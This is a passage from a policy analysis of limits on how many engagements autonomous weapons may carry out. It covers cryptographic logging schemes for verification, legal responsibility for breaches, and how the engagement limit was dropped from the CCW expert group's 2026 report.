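The last sentence gives legal reviewers the documents they need when the software changes, as Goussac and Boulanin also recommend. They insist that states be able to test suppliers' claims independently, with their own experts or trusted outside evaluators. In November 2025, Britain began piloting a platform that measures AI models against defence benchmarks. A good score would not establish that a complete weapon stops at its cap, because that depends on the wiring as well as the model.

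Militaries are under pressure to buy faster than such checks allow. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator initiative set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how its responsible-AI guidance would work at that speed. Ukrainian units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online marketplace. The products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. A unit that buys from a catalogue cannot negotiate a clause like the one above, so the marketplace itself would have to make the limits a condition of listing.

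Contracts and tests mainly reassure the government that pays for them. A rival government will rarely see either and would have little reason to trust what it was shown.

### What inspectors cannot see

Inspecting a weapon's hardware is a familiar part of arms control. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, inspectors visited bases and counted tanks and guns. Inspectors could likewise confirm that a munition has one warhead or that a magazine holds a certain number of rounds.

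Inspectors could learn almost nothing about a limit in software by examining a drone's hardware, because the same drone can fire only on a human command or choose its own targets, depending on its program. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers advance verification virtually impossible. Armed forces would regard an inspection of their code as far too intrusive, and even if they allowed one, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to verify, since weapon mounts are visible from outside, but about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

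### Sealed records

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed checking what a weapon had done instead of what it could do. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote for a group of academics who want most autonomous weapons banned, so their scheme is meant to prove that a person chose each target. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme works as follows:

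1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console, whose design is public, calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box".
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately detects each shot or launch and records when it happened.
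4. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the hashes and times. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If a strike looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and recalculates the hash. A mismatch means that somebody has altered the record.

The command must also come before the shot. If the weapon's box shows a launch with no earlier command from a registered console, the weapon may have fired by itself.

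States could adapt this scheme to autonomous weapons with an engagement cap. If the glass box stored the code of the latest activation beside each shot, inspectors could count the shots that followed each activation and measure the time from activation to the last shot, all without video. They would need the full record to find out what the weapon hit or whether the commander had good reasons for the limits.

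Gubrud and Altmann expected that anyone who stole the collected codes would find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the times would show an enemy when a unit had fired and how often.

In the 2024 version, Altmann suggests that the organisation request records only after they have lost their military relevance, perhaps months later but probably not much more than a year. It could choose strikes at random as well as on suspicion. Suppose a state carried out 1,000 strikes, 20 of them in breach of the treaty. If the organisation examined 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 would be about

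$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

That assumes an unlawful strike can be recognized from its record, but a video of an operator pressing a button does not prove that the operator thought about the target. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, and Altmann calls for systematic study of how states might cheat.

Weapons that destroy themselves also destroy their glass boxes, so Altmann proposes that they send the recorded data to the control station just before impact. If the enemy had jammed the link, only the record of the weapon's activation would survive.

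Many officials would object that no state at war will hand over such records, however sound the cryptography. Altmann replies that armed forces already record remote attacks routinely, that the hashes reveal nothing about tactics, and that the added cost is negligible. These answers are more convincing about collecting the hashes than about releasing the records. Footage from a year ago can still reveal how well a sensor sees at night, and the sensor may stay in service for twenty years. A government that has committed a serious violation also has the strongest reason to refuse. A treaty could count an unexplained refusal as a breach, so that refusing would at least have consequences, but it could not force the government to release the records. Altmann considers political will the main obstacle. As a more modest start, states could give their hashes to a trusted intermediary before any treaty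 exists, so that a government accused of an unlawful strike could later prove that its footage was genuine.

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) also favours checking compliance after the fact, drawing on drone forensics. Investigators who recover a crashed drone do not need its owner's permission to examine it. But the munitions most likely to leave readable memory are those that failed to explode and so killed no one.

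### What a log has to contain

A log that recorded only shots would show how many engagements took place but not how many had been authorised. To link engagements to authorisations, it would need at least the following:

| Entry | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The limits entered, when, and by whom | Who authorised how many engagements, with which munition and against what |
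| The information behind the limits and its age | Whether the limits were reasonable at the time |
| The software version and target profile | Whether this was the weapon that reviewers had approved |
| The time, place, munition and sensor data of each engagement | Whether the weapon kept to the limits |
| Re-authorisations, overrides, stop orders and the state of the radio link | Whether anyone could have intervened, and whether they tried |

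Without a log, investigators can still use fragments to identify the munition, craters to count the warheads that exploded, and witnesses or phone videos to establish the times. This evidence can be enough to show that a strike on a hospital was unlawful, but it is rarely enough to show a breach of a limit on repetition, because six explosions in four minutes could be six engagements after one activation, two activations of three engagements each, or attacks by six pilots. Altmann mentions some indirect signs of autonomy, such as reactions too quick for a person, or so many separate groups of drones that no plausible number of operators could control them. Such signs are grounds for requesting records, but they don't prove what the records contain.

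For this reason, a treaty should make keeping the log a separate duty. A state that could not produce the log would be in breach even if nobody could reconstruct the strike. The rule would need an exception because enemy fire sometimes destroys consoles, and the glass boxes' hashes would help show whether a missing record had ever existed.

### When the state is responsible

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in a war, including acts that break their orders. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a disobedient operator or the weapon, since its own forces chose to activate it.

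However, the injured side must show that the state broke an obligation. Many duties in IHL require care rather than a result, so a state could argue that it had tested the weapon properly and that the malfunction was an accident. A treaty that required states to ensure that no weapon exceeded its cap would largely remove that defence, because a ninth engagement by a weapon limited to eight would be a breach even if everyone had been careful.

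Remedies are hard to get because few courts can hear such claims. After USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility.

### When a person is responsible

Criminal courts also require proof of the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Unless another rule applies, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The Yugoslavia tribunal was somewhat stricter on commanders, holding in the Galić case that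 recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the Rome Statute.

GIGA, a German research institute, argues that when an autonomous weapon acts unlawfully, no single person understands or controls its decisions well enough to be culpable. The argument is persuasive for an unforeseeable malfunction, but people often escape prosecution for mistaken strikes with weapons that aren't autonomous. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. Its investigators explained that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

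Repeated engagements could make a commander's knowledge easier to prove. Suppose a commander knows that one match in ten is wrong. A single engagement has a 10 per cent chance of a wrong strike, but over 40 engagements, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or more than 98 per cent. A prosecutor could say that the commander knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that every large air campaign makes some mistakes, and that foreseeing them is different from directing attacks at civilians. That is a good answer to a charge of directing attacks at civilians, so the prosecutor would do better to charge the commander with launching an attack known to be clearly excessive or, in a court that recognises the crime, an indiscriminate attack.

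Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew about, or in some courts should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. A weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so if the operator lacked the necessary intent, the commander may have no crime to answer for under this doctrine. The doctrine is more useful when officers knowingly abuse the weapon's settings. For example, a general who does nothing after receiving weekly logs showing that a captain allows 40 engagements over a town can hardly claim ignorance.

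Developers are usually less directly involved in the crime. A programmer who deliberately made a weapon strike civilians could be liable as an accomplice, but one who overlooked a software fault years before the war would lack intent. Victims who sue for damages also face obstacles. In *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the Vincennes's combat system, but a US appeals court rejected the claim in 1992 because the harm arose from combat.

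The purchasing government is in a stronger position because it can enforce its contract. If the contract set a maximum of eight engagements and the weapon carried out nine, the supplier did not deliver what it promised. If the contract required only "appropriate safeguards", the two sides would argue at length over whether the supplier had breached it.

### Three breaches compared

Suppose a drone kills a family of four in each of three cases. In the first, the commander's order allows two engagements, but the operator reactivates the drone and it makes a third. In the second, the commander allows twelve engagements over a town after a glance at an old map, and the family dies in the ninth. In the third, the commander sets a careful limit of two, but a software fault lets the drone make a third.

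| | Operator exceeds the limit | Commander sets a reckless limit | Weapon breaks its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | The order and the activation log | The order, its reasons and the information available | The log, the software and the test records |
| Easiest to hold responsible | The operator, under military law | The commander | The state, and the supplier under its contract |
| Main difficulty | The operator may claim an emergency | Several limits may have been reasonable | No one may have intended or foreseen the fault |

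The operator's breach is the simplest to punish, because armed forces can discipline soldiers for disobeying an order whether or not anyone dies. A war-crimes charge would still require proof of what the operator intended or knew. The commander's case takes more judgement, but the number twelve, entered under a personal code, is strong evidence of who made the decision and what it allowed.

In the third case, there may be no guilty person. Investigators would look for somebody who knew of the fault and sent the weapon out anyway, just as specialists knew of the Patriot system's timing error before Dhahran. If they found nobody, the family's claim would be against the state.

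Fixed limits in hardware are therefore the easiest to verify before use, followed by software limits that a government tests on its own weapons. Another state can verify the hardware but has to wait for records of the software's behaviour. After harm has occurred, a limit is easiest to attribute to a person if a named commander entered it for that mission and the weapon logged it. If the manufacturer's cap was the only limit and the weapon stayed within it, the decision that mattered may be one that a procurement committee made ten years earlier.

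## What have states proposed and agreed?

In the first half of 2026, the draft text that governments were considering in Geneva recommended limiting how many engagements an autonomous weapon could carry out. The final report, which the GGE adopted on 4 September, apparently does not include that recommendation.

### How the limit entered the draft

The GGE decides by consensus, so any of the CCW's 128 member states can block a text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group nevertheless agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group's 2023 report did not define "scale", which could mean the number of engagements, the number of weapons or the size of the force.

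Later that year, member states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same document. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted the document and kept revising it as delegations commented, which is why it is called the "rolling text".

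The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 was more specific about scale, which included "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists later drafts dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026. The June draft still limited the number of engagements, according to an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) ("With a lower bar for 'human control', will AI weapons bring disaster?").

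The December draft had five measures for ensuring human judgement and control. The July draft had four, according to the ICRC working paper of August 2026. The missing measure is probably the restriction to targets that are military by nature, which the ICRC complained that states had dropped, although the December draft referred more loosely only to "military objects". The ICRC urged states to keep the detail of the other four measures. It did not ask them to restore a limit on engagements, although it recommends one elsewhere. This may mean that the July draft still contained the limit, or that the ICRC had other priorities.

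### A recommendation without a number

The December clause recommended that states ensure the people responsible for a weapon's use could adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the scale of the operation. The clause used "should", whereas the same draft prohibited attacks on civilians. It also set no maximum number of engagements. A government that allowed forty could have said its commanders had anticipated the effects of all forty, and other governments would have had no agreed figure to cite against it.

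The clause applied to states, not directly to commanders or manufacturers. A defence ministry could have complied by requiring a counter in every munition, by making commanders enter a maximum before each mission, or by setting a limit in the rules of engagement.

Its wording could support any of these. The number of engagements that a weapon "can undertake" sounds like a property of the weapon, but deciding the scale of an operation is a commander's job. A separate paragraph stated that the draft's prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons. Engineers would therefore at least have had to consider how users could limit engagements, even without building in a cap.

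The word "autonomously" also raised the question of whether re-authorisation restarts the count of engagements. If a weapon stops after three engagements and a commander authorises three more, it has arguably carried out only three autonomously each time, even though the clause was about the scale of the whole operation.

The clause could still have been useful, because members of a parliament, or another government, could have asked a defence ministry what maximum it had set for a particular weapon and why. A ministry that had never considered what the maximum should be would have been ignoring a recommendation its own government had accepted.

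### The last week of drafting

The GGE's final session began on 31 August. On the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half left, the Chair circulated a revised draft and explained his changes. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript rather than an official record, shows how much he had already conceded to get agreement.

The Chair had removed a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. Some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it was treaty language, but he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He therefore left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted this.

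The Chair's worry about "should" applies much less to a limit on engagements, because existing law sets no maximum number. A recommendation to choose one would have added guidance without weakening an existing rule.

The Chair had also split one of the measures on human control in two. Some delegations thought its opening words were the important part, while others considered the rest essential. He did not identify the measure, but two in the December draft could be divided this way. One concerned the chain of command, and the other began with anticipating and controlling effects and ended with the number of engagements. If he meant the second, the limit on engagements was still in the draft on 3 September, and states removed it in the last two days.

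Most delegations that spoke that day could accept the new draft. Switzerland called it the minimum substantive basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. Brazil considered any further weakening of the text untenable. Russia welcomed the draft but wanted more "fine-tuning", and the United States said the main remaining task was to make sure the text stated the law accurately.

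The Chair's 3 September draft still contained the disputed terms on predictability, with added explanations, but the final report left them out. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The meeting finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is dated 4 September because the Chair had formally stopped the clock.

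The states that had warned against further deletions joined the consensus anyway. They probably had little choice, because without a report they would have had no agreed text on which to base a request for treaty negotiations in November. Delegations that did not want a treaty had less to lose if the session failed, which gave them a stronger bargaining position. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026), an account of the group's March session, had already included a warning against reaching consensus by deleting paragraphs.

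### Which clauses disappeared

Hankyoreh 21 compared the published report with the June draft and found that states had removed six safeguards. Other accounts confirm some of these deletions better than the rest.

| Safeguard in the June draft | Other evidence about its removal |
|---|---|
| A limit on the number of autonomous engagements | None; Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not mention it |
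| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Human Rights Watch also reports that these terms went |
| A ban on use if users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Israel and the United States argued against the wording on 2 September |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The Chair announced the removal on 3 September |
| No substantial change to targets or mission parameters without human action or approval | Türkiye still referred to a paragraph on mission parameters on 4 September |
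| Review of later modifications to a weapon | A paragraph on legal reviews remained, but Human Rights Watch reports that references to development went |

The evidence conflicts on whether the report kept paragraph 36(d), which dealt with mission parameters. Türkiye said in the last formal session before the report's adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, that the paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. States may have deleted the paragraph that night, or they may have kept a weaker version that Hankyoreh 21 did not count. If they deleted it, the report lost its most direct protection against a weapon that loosens its own limits during a mission.

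Hankyoreh 21 is the only source for the removal of the limit on engagements, but its account is specific. The removal may make little practical difference, because the 2023 report already recommends limiting "scale", which can still cover the number of engagements. However, negotiators who want an explicit limit will now have to explain why the group dropped the one in its draft.

The removal of all references to design and development may matter more for built-in limits. Under the December draft, states were to consider its measures when designing a weapon as well as when using it. Without those references, the agreed text emphasises duties on users, although some of those duties will be hard to perform with a weapon that has no timer, counter or off-switch.

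### The argument over effects

The ban on using weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit would have applied to repeated engagements even without setting a maximum number. A commander who could foresee the results of only two strikes would have had to stop after the second.

On 2 September, Israel asked to keep the requirement to limit effects but drop the requirement to anticipate them. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack. It argued that an attack's lawfulness does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's effects, because unexpected things happen constantly in war. The United States objected that the ban duplicated another paragraph, which allowed the weapons' use only in accordance with international law.

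The wording of Additional Protocol I partly supports Israel's position. The Protocol's rule on indiscriminate attacks refers to weapons whose effects cannot be limited as it requires, and does not mention anticipation. But the Protocol's proportionality rule requires a forecast of civilian harm. One delegation, quoted in another UN transcript, wanted to keep "anticipated" for this reason, arguing that the legal standard is forward-looking but does not require perfect prediction.

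Austria said it could not understand the objections, because the clause had long been in the draft, fully reflected existing law and had not been a problem for any delegation before. Panama supported Spain and others that refused to accept so many deletions so late. Lateness is a fair complaint about the process, but it does not address Israel's legal point. A better answer is that the December version banned only the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", so it required no more foresight than existing law.

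The American objection is harder to assess. A clause that only repeats the law does no harm unless its new wording changes the law slightly, which the United States said it wanted to avoid. A specific clause is also easier to apply. An instruction not to activate a weapon whose effects nobody on the staff can foresee helps a lieutenant much more than "Comply with IHL".

### Predictability and traceability

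Russia, India and Israel also said on 2 September that the meaning of terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" was unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham replied that AI and robotics specialists already used these terms. For autonomous weapons, the representative defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Predictability was defined as being able to form reliable expectations of the weapon's outputs, actions and performance in foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability as being able to understand those outputs, actions and performance.

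Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable systems. Pakistan had the stronger argument, because the standard in the July draft, as the ICRC describes it, was that functions be "adequately predictable and reliable". The objectors had a stronger case on explainability. Engineers often cannot say why a neural network classified a particular object as a tank, so a strict reading of the term could exclude most systems built on machine learning.

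Traceability is much easier to achieve because it mostly requires a log. A state would also need that log to prove that a weapon had kept to its cap. Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended engagements. Mexico also welcomed both terms in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), and it wanted tests that reflected how unpredictable real combat is.

### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"

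Delegations also spent a good deal of the final week on the word order of one phrase. The June draft required "human judgement and control", which the final report changed to "control and human judgement".

Pakistan had explained the ideas of judgement and control at the group's session in September 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. Control is the ability to carry out those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. Control also includes setting the area, duration and kind of target.

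In the June wording, "human" plausibly describes both "judgement" and "control", but in the final wording it describes only "judgement". Portugal and Pakistan feared that "control" could then mean control by the machine alone. The United States was among those that wanted the change. According to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it had objected at an online consultation in May 2025 to treating "human control" as a legal standard and to combining it with judgement in a single package.

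The word order affects how far technical constraints can satisfy the requirement. If a manufacturer fixes a cap of eight engagements and a commander launches the weapon without thinking about the number, a critic could say under the June wording that no human in the operation controlled how many engagements took place. Under the final wording, the state could answer that the cap provided the control and that the commander used judgement in deciding to launch. A cap that the commander enters for each mission would satisfy either version.

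Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Türkiye stated for the record that the final wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

A separate proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operated. The delegation that defended the word "anticipated" objected that this implied constant control, contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in practice. The objection is reasonable for a munition searching beyond radio range, but less convincing for one that could stop after two engagements and wait for a new decision.

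### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The final report contains an agreed description of these weapons, something the group had failed to produce for years. Paragraph 25 refers to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able, without an operator intervening, to find, choose and strike a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

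Before the report was adopted, the Chair put on record his understanding that this paragraph covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of the purpose they were designed for or their main function. He also understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the phrase about loss of life. On that reading, the paragraph covers Phalanx, which normally fires at missiles, because in automatic mode it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. A future instrument that set a low cap for all weapons under this definition would therefore need an exception for ships' guns.

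In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari questions the words "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated" in the June draft. The earlier phrase limited the system to parts the weapon needed to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and any of several weapons strike it, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. He points out that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review.

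These shifting roles would make a cap on engagements per system even harder to apply, because each launcher could form a new system with whichever sensors it used.

The Chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have chosen only a category of target and the system selects which objects in that category to strike, the weapon falls within the definition.

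Suppose a unit identifies a column of ten tanks and sends ten drones to destroy it. On the Chair's reading, this is not the use of an autonomous weapon, because the unit selected the targets. No limit based on the definition would apply, even though one human decision leads to ten engagements. If the unit sent the same drones to destroy any tanks they found in a valley, the drones would select the targets, so the definition and any limit based on it would apply.

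That is sensible as long as the column stays together. But like the American directive's exception for selected target groups, the Chair's reading leaves open what happens if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and how recent the identification must be. No delegation objected at that session, but he gave the explanation orally, and states could dispute it in later talks.

### What the ICRC wanted to add

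The ICRC told states in August that the July draft was a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but proposed two additions. One would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The other would have banned developing or using those "designed or used" so that people trigger them, or those with target profiles that otherwise represent people.

The second proposal borrows the phrase "presence, proximity or contact" from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The words "or used" would also cover an army that attacked people using a target profile that the manufacturer had described as one for vehicles. The ICRC also argued that limits on how armies used weapons built to attack people would not be enough, because police forces, armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

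States appear to have adopted neither addition, so the report limits the number of engagements and the choice of targets less strictly than the ICRC thinks necessary.

The report is also not binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no obligations and that even its "must" paragraphs only reflected duties each state already had. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

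### The Review Conference

The GGE's report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. A week after the report's adoption, states differed widely on how to continue the work at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied in effect that more discussion would solve nothing, and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

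Support for a treaty was broad by then. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members, a majority. Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a state can favour a binding instrument without agreeing to start negotiating one in the CCW.

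Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, the attempt failed on 21 November, when negotiators could not overcome Russian objections in an all-night session. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both Russia and the United States.

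The conference instead gave the GGE a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. The group will work on the text until 2028, according to the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons; drafting to continue until 2028"). The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

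Some newspapers treated this as progress. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says that countries opened a path towards an international agreement, though states with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The mandate falls well short of what Austria wanted, but it goes further than the open-ended discussion Russia had asked for in September, because the group now has to produce an instrument and not just a list of its possible elements.

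The new mandate changes the timetable for agreeing a limit on engagements more than it changes who can block one. Any state can propose restoring the wording dropped in September, and any other member can block it. States that lose patience could negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and others did to ban anti-personnel mines, but Russia has called moving the talks to another forum counterproductive, and the states that make the most advanced weapons could stay away. If the talks remain in the GGE, opponents of binding rules can block a limit on engagements in the text and, separately, a recommendation that the text be binding.
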